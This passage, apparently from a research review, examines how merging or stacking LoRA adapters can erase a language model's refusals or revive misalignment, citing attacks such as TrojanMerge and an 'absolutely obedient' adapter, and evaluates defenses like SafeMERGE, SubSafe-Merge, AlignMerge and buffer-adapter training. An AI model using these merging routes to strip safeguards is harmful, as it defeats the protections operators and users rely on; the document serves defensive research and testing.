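Zhou and Rodolà also asked whether merging can produce an ability that is weak in both parents. They used activation oracles, which are adapters that let a model read another model's internal activations and answer questions about them. One parent had learned to classify activations, and the other to answer questions about a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. A joint oracle had trained on both tasks. The researchers tested whether each oracle could name a secret word that the target model had learned to conceal, a task none of the oracles had trained on.

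On Qwen3-8B, the joint oracle named the secret word on 23.7% of the test prompts. Neither parent exceeded 9.5%, and the merges scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best merge reached 53% of the joint oracle's success rate on secret words, compared with 84% of its classification accuracy above chance.

To explain the shortfall, Zhou and Rodolà looked for the numbers α and β that minimise

‖Δ_joint − αΔ₁ − βΔ₂‖²

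The weighted sum of the parents closest to the joint oracle's weight change accounted for only 37% of the squared size of that change on Qwen3-8B and 30% on Gemma-2-9B. Choosing separate coefficients for each part of the network raised these figures to 40% and 33%. The part of the change that no such sum could reach scored 0% on every secret word when used alone. Gradually adding it back to the best sum restored the ability almost linearly. Joint training had produced a useful weight change that no weighted sum of these parents contains.

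Zhou and Rodolà conclude that merging "cannot create" an ability of this kind. Their evidence is good for these two parents and this task, but it does not show that merges cannot create new harms. A merge that cannot reproduce one set of weights might still produce the same behaviour with different weights. Even in this experiment, the best merge reached 12.6% while neither parent exceeded 9.5%, so merging did add a little.

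More importantly, a new harm often requires no new ability. A base model may already know how to write malware but refuse to do it. Two adapters that each weaken the refusal can together make the model comply, as in the refusal-threshold example. Ding's paired adapters caused this kind of failure when stacked. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports an attack called TrojanMerge that causes it through merging. In tests on nine language models and four merging methods, the merged models gave harmful responses up to 85.4% of the time, although each model remained safe alone. Both results show that combining models can create harm, but neither measures how often this happens by accident.

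### Merging recognition with refusal

Protective traits can fade too, even when no component is harmful. Hu and colleagues showed this with diluted chat models. The study by Choudhary and colleagues is more surprising because both models they merged had safety training.

The recognition model and the refusal model are both full fine-tunes of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model. The recognition model learned from the CARES dataset to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale. The refusal model learned to refuse jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 examples.

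Choudhary and colleagues merged the two models in equal proportions, using four methods: linear averaging, SLERP, TIES and DARE-TIES (DARE followed by TIES). SLERP follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line. The recognition model had trained on only about 9,000 examples, so they repeated the experiment with a refusal model trained on 9,000 examples to match. Where a cell below has two figures, the first comes from the full refusal data and the second from the matched data.

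| Model | Correct harm grade | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Recognition model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal model | 0.8% / 0.4% | 88.0% / 77.0% | 73.8% / 69.1% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% / 10.5% | 81.1% / 58.8% | 81.0% / 81.9% |
| SLERP merge | 12.9% / 10.5% | 81.2% / 58.8% | 80.5% / 81.9% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% / 0.4% | 82.2% / 69.2% | 74.3% / 79.1% |
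| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% / 20.0% | 85.3% / 29.2% | 72.9% / 92.4% |

With the full data, every merged model kept the refusal trait but lost the recognition trait. The merged models also refused 19% to 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the base. A hospital that wanted a model to distinguish worrying questions from dangerous ones would have got one that refused too much and could not make that distinction.

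The scores may overstate the loss of recognition. Random guessing among four equally common grades would be right 25% of the time, so a score near 0 suggests that a model mostly failed to give a valid grade. The merged models may still have been able to judge, to some extent, how harmful a prompt was, but no longer answered in the required format. Answer format also affects the refusal column. The recognition model probably refused so few jailbreaks because it answered them with a grade, which would count as a failure to refuse even though it gives the attacker no help.

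Choudhary and colleagues attribute the outcome to the sizes of the weight changes. The refusal model's change was four to five times as large as the other model's in every layer, and the two changes were almost orthogonal, so they did not directly oppose each other. Where the two changes to a weight had opposite signs, the refusal model's sign prevailed 73.5% of the time, which gives it an advantage under TIES.

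The matched-data experiment supports this explanation only in part. It greatly reduced the number of large changes in the refusal model, which should have helped recognition. Recognition rose from 0.8% to 20.0% under DARE-TIES but fell slightly under the other three methods. Another possibility is that the recognition skill is lost at half strength, whatever model it is combined with. Zhou and Rodolà's medical adapter lost nearly all its broad misalignment at half strength, and a fine-grained skill could be lost just as easily. Testing the recognition model alone at half strength would help settle this, but Choudhary and colleagues do not report such a test.

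The DARE-TIES row is the most worrying for an operator, because the merge refused 85.3% of jailbreaks with the full data but only 29.2% with the smaller dataset. That is almost the same as the untrained base, although the refusal model trained on the smaller dataset still refused 77.0% on its own. An operator who validated the method on the first pair of models would have badly overestimated how often the second merge refuses jailbreaks. The study covers one very small model, one pair of skills and one mixing weight, so it can't show how common such reversals are.

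### A safety adapter beside task adapters

An operator is more likely to combine a safety adapter with adapters for ordinary tasks. *LoRI* tests this case with four standard LoRA adapters on Llama-3-8B, one trained on safety instructions and the others on language understanding, mathematics and code. The safety adapter alone refused 91.6% of the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI test. After all four were merged with equal weights, the refusal rate depended on the merging method.

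| Method | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Safety adapter alone | 91.6% |
| Exact sum of products (concatenation) | 84.4% |
| Sum of factors | 79.4% |
| TIES | 77.8% |
| Removing small entries | 74.4% |
| DARE | 74.1% |

The safety adapter still works after merging, but less well. On its own, it failed to refuse 8.4% of the requests, while the merged adapters failed to refuse 15.6% to 25.9%. *LoRI*'s own adapters, whose weight changes are nearly orthogonal, did better, but their refusal rate still fell from 92.8% to 86.6% with the best merging method. The paper concludes that merging is inadequate for applications that need strong safety guarantees, and recommends training each task adapter on top of the safety adapter instead. The results do not include the safety adapter alone at its reduced mixing weight, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the lower weight and how much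 from the task adapters.

Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*, combined a safety adapter for Llama-2-7B-chat with what they call a task adapter. The task adapter's 30 training examples taught the model to be an absolutely obedient agent, a known way to break refusals. They gave the safety adapter weight λ and the task adapter weight 1 − λ, and varied λ.

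| Safety adapter's mixing weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with the highest harm score | 44.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 32.9% | 2.0% |

An operator who tested the pair at 0.4 and deployed it at 0.3 would see a harm rate about 16 times the one in the test report. At 0.4 the model also refused safe prompts that sounded dangerous.

Gudipudi and colleagues credit the safety adapter with the improvement, but each increase in its weight also weakened the obedience adapter. At λ = 0.4, the obedience adapter was at 60% strength. At that same strength, Zhou and Rodolà's harmful medical adapter lost 90% of its broad misalignment when combined with a benign adapter that had no safety training. Some of the fall to 2.0% could therefore have happened without a safety adapter, which could be tested by running the obedience adapter alone at 60%. The experiment is also a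 poor guide to the weight a safety adapter would need alongside an ordinary mathematics or code adapter, where it would have less to overcome.

### How both kinds of trait escape component tests

Zhou and Rodolà's results suggest how two adapters could pass a safety test separately and fail it together, even if nobody designed them to do so. Suppose one person publishes the bad-medical adapter at half its trained strength, and another publishes the risky-financial adapter, also at half strength. The medical adapter would probably pass a test for broad misalignment, since an equal mix with a benign adapter kept only about 1% of the behaviour. An operator who stacks the two gets ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂, which is essentially the equal merge that kept 95% of the misalignment on Qwen. The financial adapter might fail its own test, because the financial adapters kept more of their misalignment than the medical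 ones when diluted. But the medical adapter's good result would not show how much misalignment it adds to the pair. Weak training could produce the same situation by accident, if two adapters each learned a little of the same bad behaviour.

Averaging a safety adapter with other adapters can weaken it so much that the model stops refusing harmful requests, even if the other adapters have no effect on refusals. Suppose a pretrained base has a refusal score of −1.0 on a harmful request, so it complies, and a safety adapter adds 2.0, which raises the score to 1.0, so the model refuses. The operator then averages the safety adapter with three task adapters that don't affect refusals, giving each adapter a weight of 0.25. The safety adapter now adds only 0.5, so the merged model has a score of −0.5 and complies. If the operator had instead stacked the four adapters at full weight, the score would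 have stayed at 1.0.

The task adapters don't cause the average to fail, so testing them can't predict the failure. A tester could predict it by running the safety adapter at a quarter of its strength, which a full-strength test doesn't cover.

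## Can the way adapters are merged preserve safety?

Averaging can weaken a safety adapter until the model stops refusing, and stacking can avoid that. A developer who controls the merge can be more precise by removing the part of each weight change that seems to affect refusals, repairing only the layers that look damaged, or adding an adapter trained to refuse. These methods usually lower the rate of harmful replies in their developers' own tests. An operator with a large collection of adapters also needs to know whether findings about one adapter hold for an untested set.

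### Projecting out a safety subspace

Projection assumes that a model's refusals depend on a small number of directions in its weights, called the safety subspace. A developer estimates those directions, removes the part of each weight change that lies along them, and merges the rest.

Suppose a weight change consists of two numbers, and the safety subspace is the single direction u = (0.6, 0.8). If the first adapter's change is (2, 1), its component along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The part inside the subspace is 2u = (1.2, 1.6), and the projection keeps the remainder, (0.8, −0.6). The overlap is the share of the change's squared size that lies inside the subspace, which is 4/5 = 0.8 here.

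| | Weight change | Part inside the subspace | Part the projection keeps | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter 1 | (2, 1) | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 |
| Adapter 2 | (−1, 2) | (0.6, 0.8) | (−1.6, 1.2) | 0.2 |
| Sum | (1, 3) | (1.8, 2.4) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.9 |

Projecting each adapter and then adding them gives the same result as adding them and then projecting the sum. So if a developer projects every adapter in a collection, any weighted sum of them, however many it includes, does not move the model along u at all.

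In this example, however, the sum has a higher overlap than either adapter, because the parts outside the subspace partly cancel while the parts inside it add up. An operator who accepted any weight change with an overlap below 0.85 would approve both adapters but reject their sum.

Ma, Shi and colleagues, who built SkillSafe-Bench, also propose a projection method called SubSafe-Merge. To estimate the subspace used in the projection, they started with each chat model's weights and subtracted those of a public copy that someone had edited to remove refusals. In each layer they kept the few directions that accounted for most of the difference (eight in the main experiments).

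They checked the estimate by removing the top direction from Qwen2.5-7B's own weights. The static attack success rate rose from 20% to 64%, while accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 80% to 79%. This is good evidence that the direction matters for refusals and hardly matters for mathematics, though refusals may also depend on other things.

They then merged several unsafe or weakened models into Qwen at a mixing weight of 0.6, with and without the projection. Qwen alone complied with about 20% of the requests.

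| Model merged into Qwen | Overlap | Plain merge | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed by the same recipe that defined the subspace | 0.99 | 46% | 18% |
| Refusals removed by another recipe | 0.32 | 62% | 42% |
| Trained on Alpaca's general instructions | 0.034 | 28% | 29% |
| Refusals removed by further training | 0.001 | 47% | 45% |

The paper's main success is in the first row, where mathematics accuracy stayed at 80%. But the overlap was 0.99, so the projection deleted about 99% of the squared size of the weight change and nearly restored the original Qwen. Qwen alone also scored 80% in mathematics, so the projection had no gain in that skill to preserve. An operator could have got nearly the same model by leaving out the unsafe model. A much more informative test would use a model that had gained a useful skill and lost its refusals in the same round of training.

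In the last row, the merged-in model complied with 63% of harmful requests on its own. Its developer had removed the refusals through further training instead of editing them out. That change lay almost entirely outside the subspace, so the projection barely affected it. The adaptive attack GCG succeeded on 62% of requests before the projection and 60% after. The Alpaca row matters more to an ordinary operator because nobody had tried to make that model unsafe. Its small loss of safety also came from outside the subspace, so the projection did not reduce it.

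The method can't repair weaknesses in the base either. On Mistral, it lowered the static rate for the same-recipe merge from 59% to the base's 48%, but the rate under GCG barely changed, from 68% to 66%. On Qwen, six well-known framings of each request succeeded 76% of the time on both the base and the repaired merge.

Ma, Shi and colleagues also tried using the overlap to screen adapters without harmful prompts. Adapters for mathematics, code, medicine, finance and law all had an overlap of about 0.001. For a random change to a matrix with 4,096 rows, the expected overlap with an eight-direction subspace is 8/4,096, or about 0.002. So these adapters overlap with the safety directions about as much as a random change would.

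Dangerous models can have overlaps just as low. Of six public versions of Qwen with their refusals supposedly removed, three had overlaps between 0.001 and 0.003, and they complied with 63%, 42% and 21% of harmful requests. No cut-off separates the two that complied most often from a law adapter. The researchers acknowledge that testing a model directly is more sensitive than measuring overlap. A high overlap is a good reason to reject an adapter, but a low one is very weak evidence that it is safe.

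### Repairing selected layers

Some methods add safety training back instead of only removing damage. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) combines a task adapter with a safety adapter, but only in layers where the task adapter appears to have weakened the model's safety training.

To find those layers, they subtract the pretrained model's weights from the chat model's, which gives a matrix V for each layer. They then compute

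ρ = cos(Δ, VVᵀΔ)

where Δ is the task adapter's change to that layer and the cosine measures how closely two changes point the same way. If ρ is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, they replace Δ with a weighted average of the task and safety adapters' changes. They leave the other layers alone.

In the two-number example, if V points along u, then ρ is 0.89 for adapter 1 and 0.45 for adapter 2. With a threshold of 0.7, SafeMERGE would keep adapter 1 unchanged and repair adapter 2. SubSafe-Merge would do nearly the reverse, deleting most of adapter 1 and little of adapter 2. The two methods estimate their subspaces from different pairs of models, which may explain how both can work. The difference between a chat model and a pretrained one contains everything the model learned in between, including how to follow instructions, so a change along it may have little to do with refusals.

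Reversing every sign in Δ also leaves ρ unchanged, so a weight change that exactly undid the chat model's training would get the same score as one that repeated it. Djuhera and colleagues say a low score means that an update is orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction, but under their formula it can indicate only the orthogonal case.

Even so, their measured results are strong. They trained adapters for school mathematics and for biomedical questions on four chat models. The table shows the share of replies to DirectHarm, a fixed set of harmful requests, that Llama Guard 3 marked as unsafe. The mathematics result comes before the biomedical one.

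| Model | Chat model alone | With task adapter | After SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0% | 27.8% / 12.5% | 7.5% / 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 28.3% / 23.5% | 8.8% / 9.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 25.3% / 26.0% | 8.2% / 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 22.1% / 20.2% | 10.1% / 11.1% |

SafeMERGE reduced the share of unsafe responses in all eight cases, and in six of them the merged model was safer than the original chat model. Task accuracy was never more than half a point below the task adapter's, and in some cases it was higher. This is good evidence that an operator can repair one damaged adapter with little loss of accuracy, at least when harmful requests are plainly worded.

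The safety adapter probably accounts for much of the safety gain. Raising the threshold, which applies the adapter to more layers, made the models even safer but less accurate. The choice of layers also matters. When the researchers chose layers by the size of the change instead of its direction, 17.4% of Llama-3.1's responses were unsafe and its mathematics accuracy dropped from 78% to 42%. Comparing selection by ρ with random selection of the same number of layers would show how much the score contributes.

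Ma, Shi and colleagues compared SubSafe-Merge with their own version of SafeMERGE, and the two gave almost identical static rates, 18% and 17%. Their version deletes a layer's whole update when too much of it lies inside the safety subspace, and it uses no safety adapter. The published SafeMERGE leaves such layers unchanged and repairs the others. Because of these differences, the comparison is weak evidence of which published method is better.

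### Penalising movement along sensitive directions

Deleting every change inside a subspace may remove useful ones. *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) proposes AlignMerge, which instead discourages movement along safety-related directions without forbidding it.

Fisher information measures how much a model's output probabilities change when its weights move slightly in a given direction. AlignMerge uses it to find the directions that strongly affect the model's output on safety prompts. It then looks for the merged weight change that minimises the sum of three terms: its distance from the specialists' changes, a penalty for moving along those sensitive directions, and a penalty if the merged model's alignment score falls below a chosen minimum.

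Suppose a plain average of the specialists would move the model by 3 along one sensitive direction, and the penalty factor there is 4. If we leave out the alignment score, AlignMerge minimises (δ − 3)² + 4δ² over the movement δ, which gives δ = 0.6, a fifth of the plain average's movement. Projection would remove all movement in that direction.

By Roy and colleagues' derivation, minimising the distance term alone gives an ordinary weighted average, despite the Fisher geometry. Any safety benefit over such an average must come from the two penalties or the mixing weights. The mixing weights are larger for models with better alignment scores, which would favour the safety-trained model in each merge, so the penalties may not account for all of the benefit.

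On Llama-3-8B, they merged the chat model with a safety-trained model and specialists.

| Model | Toxic replies | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 18.4% | 78.2 |
| Safety-trained model | 6.1% | 74.6 |
| Two specialists, each alone | 25.8%, 24.1% | 82.4, 83.1 |
| Plain average | 22.7% | 82.0 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3% | 82.0 |
| AlignMerge without the penalty on sensitive directions | 14.7% | 82.6 |
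| AlignMerge without the minimum alignment score | 13.9% | 82.3 |

AlignMerge's toxicity was close to the safety-trained model's, and it kept nearly all of the specialists' skill. Both penalties seem to help, since removing either one raised toxicity. Averages over four other model families show a similar pattern. These merges involve one or two specialists, more than SubSafe-Merge or SafeMERGE combined at once. But toxicity isn't the same as compliance with harmful requests, and each merge includes a model trained for safety, so the results can't show whether ordinary specialists preserve refusals by themselves.

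Unlike the other safeguards, the minimum alignment score must be computed on the merged model, so an operator can't use it to approve a new set of adapters without merging them and measuring the result. It is also only a penalty, and the researchers still report violations in 3.2% of cases on Llama-3-8B. They say it does not guarantee safety in general. Their approximation holds only for small movements away from the chat model, and they did not run a separate adaptive search against each merged model.

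### Protecting refusals while an adapter trains

Developers who train their own adapters can prevent damage to safety before it happens. *SaLoRA* (2025) places a fixed matrix after the adapter's B matrix. This matrix is computed from safety examples and blocks changes to the output directions those examples rely on, so the adapter can learn the task only through the remaining directions.

This is projection applied during training. Here too, if every adapter for one base uses the same fixed matrix, their sum cannot directly move the layer's output along a blocked direction. It also shares projection's weaknesses. Refusals may depend on directions that the safety examples did not reveal, and an adapter in an earlier layer can change the input that a protected layer receives.

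Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak to Protect*, tested a related method, AsFT, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AsFT penalises training updates that point away from the difference between the chat and pretrained models. After training on mathematics examples alone, the share of harmful replies rose from 19.2% to 33.0% with ordinary training and to 21.1% with AsFT. Accuracy was 70.6% with ordinary training and 67.0% with AsFT. In the paper's timing comparison, AsFT training took 203 minutes and ordinary training took 4.

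Ham and colleagues' own method is aimed at companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which may contain harmful examples. It uses three adapters:

1. The company trains a buffer adapter that makes the model comply with harmful requests.
2. It trains a safety adapter that restores refusals while the buffer adapter is loaded.
3. It loads the buffer adapter and trains the customer's adapter on the customer's data. Because the model already complies with harmful requests, the harmful examples have little left to teach it.
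4. It removes the buffer adapter and merges the customer's adapter with the safety adapter, each at half strength.

Before the merge, the company also removes a small part of the safety adapter that overlaps with the customer's adapter. Unlike SubSafe-Merge, which protects refusals from the task, this projection protects the customer's task from the safety adapter. The table shows what each piece contributed when 10% of the customer's 1,000 examples were harmful.

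| Buffer adapter during training | Safety adapter merged in | Projection | Harmful replies | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 75.2% | 68.4% |
| Yes | No | No | 18.0% | 75.4% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 4.7% | 74.0% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 8.4% | 77.5% |
| No | Yes | No | 9.6% | 67.3% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 21.8% | 56.6% |

The full method cut harmful replies from 75.2% to 8.4% and improved accuracy. The rate of harmful replies stayed below 9% even when every customer example was harmful. The projection raised accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered safety by 3.7 points, so a company that cared only about refusals would leave it out. Some of the improvement in the fifth row may come from running the customer's adapter at half strength, since halving the strength of Zhou and Rodolà's harmful adapters removed almost all their broad misalignment. Testing the customer's adapter alone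 at half strength would show how much.

Ham and colleagues also tested against adaptive attacks, which most other work on these methods does not do. Against GCG, the merged model gave harmful replies to 3.1% of requests. Against PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, the rate was 27.0%. This was more than three times the static rate but far below the 68.4% for ordinary training.

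The company trains both the customer's adapter and the safety adapter with the buffer loaded and then runs them without it, so the method depends on both adapters keeping their behaviour when the buffer is removed. The results show that this can work for one customer adapter and one safety adapter, but they don't cover two customer adapters merged together. The buffer adapter is also a hazard, because the model gave harmful replies 88.2% of the time with it loaded. If a server enabled every attached adapter by mistake, the model could lose its refusals completely.

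### Safety adapters that read the base model

Another approach leaves the task adapters unchanged and adds a separate safeguard. *Disentangled Safety Adapters* (2025) describes small modules that read a base model's internal representations, the intermediate values it computes for each token. One kind classifies a request or reply as safe or unsafe, and another adjusts the model's output to make it safer. Because the base model has already processed the text, the module can be much smaller than a separate classifier.

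A task adapter can change the input to such a module. As in the refusal-threshold example, a module could flag a harmful request when either of two task adapters is loaded alone but miss it when both are loaded, even though the module itself hasn't changed.

AlignMerge's alignment score gives indirect evidence that this could happen in practice. The score measures how clearly safe and unsafe examples separate in a model's internal representations. Roy and colleagues report 0.62 for the Llama-3-8B chat model and 0.55 and 0.57 for the two specialists, so specialist training seems to have blurred the distinction somewhat. A good classifier might still be able to tell safe and unsafe examples apart. Measuring a given module's accuracy with each task adapter loaded would settle the question for that module.

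An operator can avoid the problem by running the safety module on the base model without any task adapter. The server first processes each request this way, then passes it to the adapted model only if the module doesn't flag it. This takes extra computation, though activated LoRA could reduce this because it already runs the early part of the prompt through the base model alone.

### What holds for an untested combination

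SafeMERGE has the best evidence for repairing a single benign adapter, and Ham and colleagues' method has the best evidence for an adapter trained on partly harmful data. AlignMerge lowered toxicity in somewhat larger merges. SubSafe-Merge works against one recipe for removing refusals, but an operator who recognises it would usually do better to reject the adapter. None of these results covers merging several ordinary task adapters without a safety-trained component.

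Projection gives an exact result about the weights for any number of adapters. If every adapter has been projected, their sum has no component inside the estimated subspace. If each adapter instead keeps a component of length at most 0.1 there, ten adapters at full strength have a combined component of at most 1. Neither result limits harmful replies, because changes outside the subspace can weaken refusals, as they did in the model that lost its refusals through further training with an overlap of 0.001. Two benign adapters could also each use up part of the refusal margin through changes outside the subspace and together exceed it.

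A safety module that reads only the unmodified base model can limit how many harmful test requests the adapted model complies with. Suppose the module blocks 380 of 400 such requests, and the server never passes a blocked request to the adapted model. If the base, the module and the numerical precision stay fixed, the module blocks the same requests whichever task adapters are loaded. The adapted model can therefore comply with at most 20 of those 400 requests, or 5%, however badly the adapters interact.

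This is bounded loss in the sense defined earlier, and it holds for combinations nobody has run. The bound covers only the requests in the test, so an attacker could still search for wordings that the module misses. It also doesn't cover harmful answers to innocent questions, such as bad medical advice. The module could classify replies as well, and it would classify a given reply the same way whichever adapters produced it. But a new combination can produce replies that no tester has seen, and nobody will know what share of those the module would catch until someone runs the combination.

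## How can the possible combinations be tested?

Someone has to run a combination to learn how it behaves, and twenty adapters allow more than a million combinations. Test results for the individual parts can help an operator decide which combinations to run, but only if the server uses the same parts that the testers examined.

### Checking that the parts are the ones tested

Aharon and colleagues merged four public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before accepting an adapter, they checked whether the base model named in its configuration file matched the one they planned to use. They also measured the total size of its weight change and rejected anything below 1.0, since an adapter that barely changes the weights should do almost nothing.

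Two candidate adapters failed. The first, a supposed code adapter, had a weight change of size 0.02 and changed no score by as much as half a point. The second is publicly listed as suitable for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file specifies Llama 3, an earlier model. The adapter runs on either model because they share an architecture. Its weight change had a size of about 46, compared with 16.6 for the largest accepted adapter.

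The researchers then measured what these two files do to a plain sum.

| Adapters added together | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| The four accepted adapters | 61.5% | 47.6% |
| The four and the near-empty adapter | 61.2% | 47.6% |
| The four and the wrong-base adapter | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| The four and both rejected adapters | 36.7% | 42.7% |
| Both rejected adapters in place of the accepted code and medical ones | 49.1% | 40.2% |

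The last row is the set they would have merged without the checks. It lost 21.7 points in mathematics, compared with 9.2 for the accepted set, and they attribute nearly all of the 12-point difference to the wrong-base adapter. According to the paper's text, adding this adapter to the accepted four lowered the score by 22.2 points, but the drop in its table is 23.4. We get the smaller figure if we subtract from the 60.3% scored in an earlier run of the four-adapter merge.

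In that earlier run, simply adding the four accepted adapters together still lowered scores by 10.5 points in mathematics and 18.3 in coding. The researchers measured this loss of capability but did not measure refusals. They also point out that an adapter can pass both checks and still contain a backdoor.

To estimate how common such problems are, they searched Hugging Face's public collection for adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and drew 40 at random for each. Only 6 of the 80, or 7.5%, passed both checks, and none of the six was for Mistral. The paper describes this as the share that passed "for their declared base", which is misleading because the base was the one the researchers searched for. Of the 62 adapters that loaded, 41 named a different base in their own files and may work on that one. Almost all the Mistral adapters, for example, named version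 0.1 or 0.2. So the 7.5% estimates how often someone who trusts the search results would get a suitable adapter, rather than the share of public adapters that are free of defects.

The size check is also less reliable than the base check. An accepted adapter for general language tasks had a size of 1.07, just above the cut-off of 1.0, but by itself it lowered the mathematics score by 5.3 points. The mathematics adapter, about 15 times as large, lowered it by 4.7 points. An adapter slightly below the cut-off could easily have a real effect too.

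A quick test of behaviour would not have replaced the base check. On ten short prompts, the model with the wrong-base adapter chose the same next token as the plain base model 80% of the time, as did the model with the accepted code adapter. The damage appeared only on the full mathematics and coding tests.

Configuration files can be wrong as well, so a careful operator would also record a hash of every base and adapter file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. Aharon and colleagues published hashes for all six of their candidates. A server that compares hashes before loading would detect if someone had replaced an adapter's weights but kept its name. The operator can't tell from a hash which base the developer trained the adapter on, so both checks are needed.

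### Counting the combinations

Suppose an operator has 20 adapters that pass these checks.

| What the operator tests | Number of configurations |
|---|---|
| Every pair | 190 |
| Every pair, with three possible mixing weights for each adapter | 1,710 |
| Every triple | 1,140 |
| Every non-empty set | 1,048,575 |
| Every non-empty set, with three possible mixing weights for each adapter | About 1.1 trillion |

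Each adapter in a pair can take one of three mixing weights, so each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 settings. Each of the 20 adapters can be either present or absent, so there are 2²⁰ − 1 possible sets with at least one adapter.

A static test of all the pairs is feasible. At 400 requests per pair, it takes 76,000 replies, which a server could produce and a judge model could grade without much trouble. An adaptive test takes far more work because the tester has to search for weaknesses in each pair separately, and earlier results showed that a low rate on the static test is a poor predictor of what that search will find. A twenty-first adapter would add only 20 pairs, but it would double the number of possible sets of adapters. A new version of the base model would make all the old results out of date.

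The order of changes to a model can matter too. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* reports on 310 combinations of three other kinds of change: editing a model's stored facts, compressing it and making it unlearn material. Results depended on which change came first, and compression made editing and unlearning less effective. A plain sum of adapters is the same in any order, apart from rounding, but compressing the base before a merge can give different weights from compressing the merged model. The paper also reports that popular general-purpose benchmarks poorly measure how well two changes combine, so an operator should not count a good benchmark score as a safety test of a pair.

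### What a clean result shows

A model with a pair of adapters could comply with none of 400 harmful test requests and still have a true compliance rate above zero. If the true rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no compliance is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.75%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 0.75%.

This bound applies to one pair chosen in advance. If the operator instead tests all 190 pairs, and each has a true failure rate of 1%, any given pair has a 1.8% chance of showing no failures. About three pairs would therefore pass by luck, and the operator would wrongly report that their failure rates were below 0.75%.

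A standard correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the 190 pairs, which leaves 0.026% for each. A clean result on 400 requests per pair then supports a bound of about 2% for every pair at once. Restoring the 0.75% bound would take about 1,100 clean requests per pair, or 209,000 in total. The correction is valid even if results for different pairs are related, as they will be when the pairs share an adapter.

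The statistical penalty for making many claims is fairly mild, since the bound would rise only to about 4.1% even across all 1,048,575 sets. The obstacle is running a million models and grading 419 million replies.

The assumption that requests are independent is often wrong. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) studied inoculation prompting, in which a developer explicitly asks for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model learns to show it only on request. One inoculated model gave 3 misaligned replies out of 721 (0.42%). All 721 replies answered the same eight questions, so they are much stronger evidence about those questions than about others. If whether a model fails depended entirely on the question, finding no failures on eight questions would support an upper bound of only 31% on the share of questions that cause failures. 400 prompts made by rewording 40 requests could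 provide as little evidence as 40 independent prompts, for which the bound is 7.2%.

The bound also applies only to the kinds of prompts that the tester sampled. *Conditional misalignment* examined inoculated models whose training data would otherwise have led them to identify themselves as Hitler. None did so without a system prompt, but the rate was 90% with the prompt used for inoculation, which asked for the sort of answer a well-known 20th-century person might have given. The rate was also high with slight paraphrases of that prompt. A tester who saw tens of thousands of clean replies without a system prompt would have calculated a tight bound and missed this behavior.

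### Running fewer combinations

The surest way to reduce the work is to permit fewer combinations. The operator tests perhaps ten configurations that customers actually need, stores their hashes and mixing weights, and sets the server to refuse anything else. If each of the ten passes 400 independent requests without a failure, the corrected bound on the failure rate is about 1.3% for all of them, and ten models are few enough for adaptive testing. Testers don't have to infer a combination's safety from its parts, because they have run every model that the server can run. A customer who wants an eleventh combination has to wait, but that seems well worth accepting for an operator with a modest number of uses.

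An operator who can't restrict customers this way might borrow a method from software testing called a pairwise covering design. To test a program with many settings, testers choose a small number of runs that together cover every combination of values for any two settings. With three adapters, A, B and C, four runs are enough: no adapters, A with B, A with C, and B with C. Across these runs, each pair of adapters appears with both on, both off, and each on without the other.

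For 20 adapters, the tester needs only eight runs, one of them with the base model alone. The tester assigns each adapter a different set of four of the other seven runs. There are 35 such sets, enough for all 20 adapters. Any two sets share at least one run because 4 + 4 is more than 7, so every pair of adapters runs together at least once. Because the sets differ, each adapter in a pair also runs at least once without the other.

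But a pairwise design can miss a failure that needs three adapters. In the refusal-threshold example, adapters that each used up 0.4 of the base's margin were safe in pairs but not in threes. If A, B and C are like that, the model refuses in all four runs of the small design, because none of those runs combines all three adapters.

The eight-run design also works less well for adapters than for software settings. Each run except the first contains about 11 adapters, and a plain sum of four lowered the mathematics score of Aharon and colleagues' model by 10.5 points. A sum of 11 could damage a model so badly that its answers can't be used to judge how two of those adapters would behave without the others. The extra adapters can also hide a bad pair, for example if one of them strengthens refusals.

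Smaller sets reduce the first problem. A triple contains three pairs, and 67 well-chosen triples include all 190 pairs. This takes about a third as many tests as running each pair separately, and it also tests 67 of the 1,140 triples. If a triple fails, the tester has only a few smaller combinations to run separately to find the cause. If it passes, the pairs inside it may still be unsafe, because the third adapter may have prevented a failure. Covering designs are therefore better for finding unsafe combinations than for approving safe ones.

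### Predicting which merges will do damage

A good predictor would let a tester skip most of the runs. The simplest one adds up the effects measured for each adapter alone. For 20 adapters, this takes 21 runs, including one for the base model, and gives an estimate for all of the roughly one million possible sets. Aharon and colleagues report mathematics scores that allow three comparisons between predicted and measured scores, though they did not set out to test this method.

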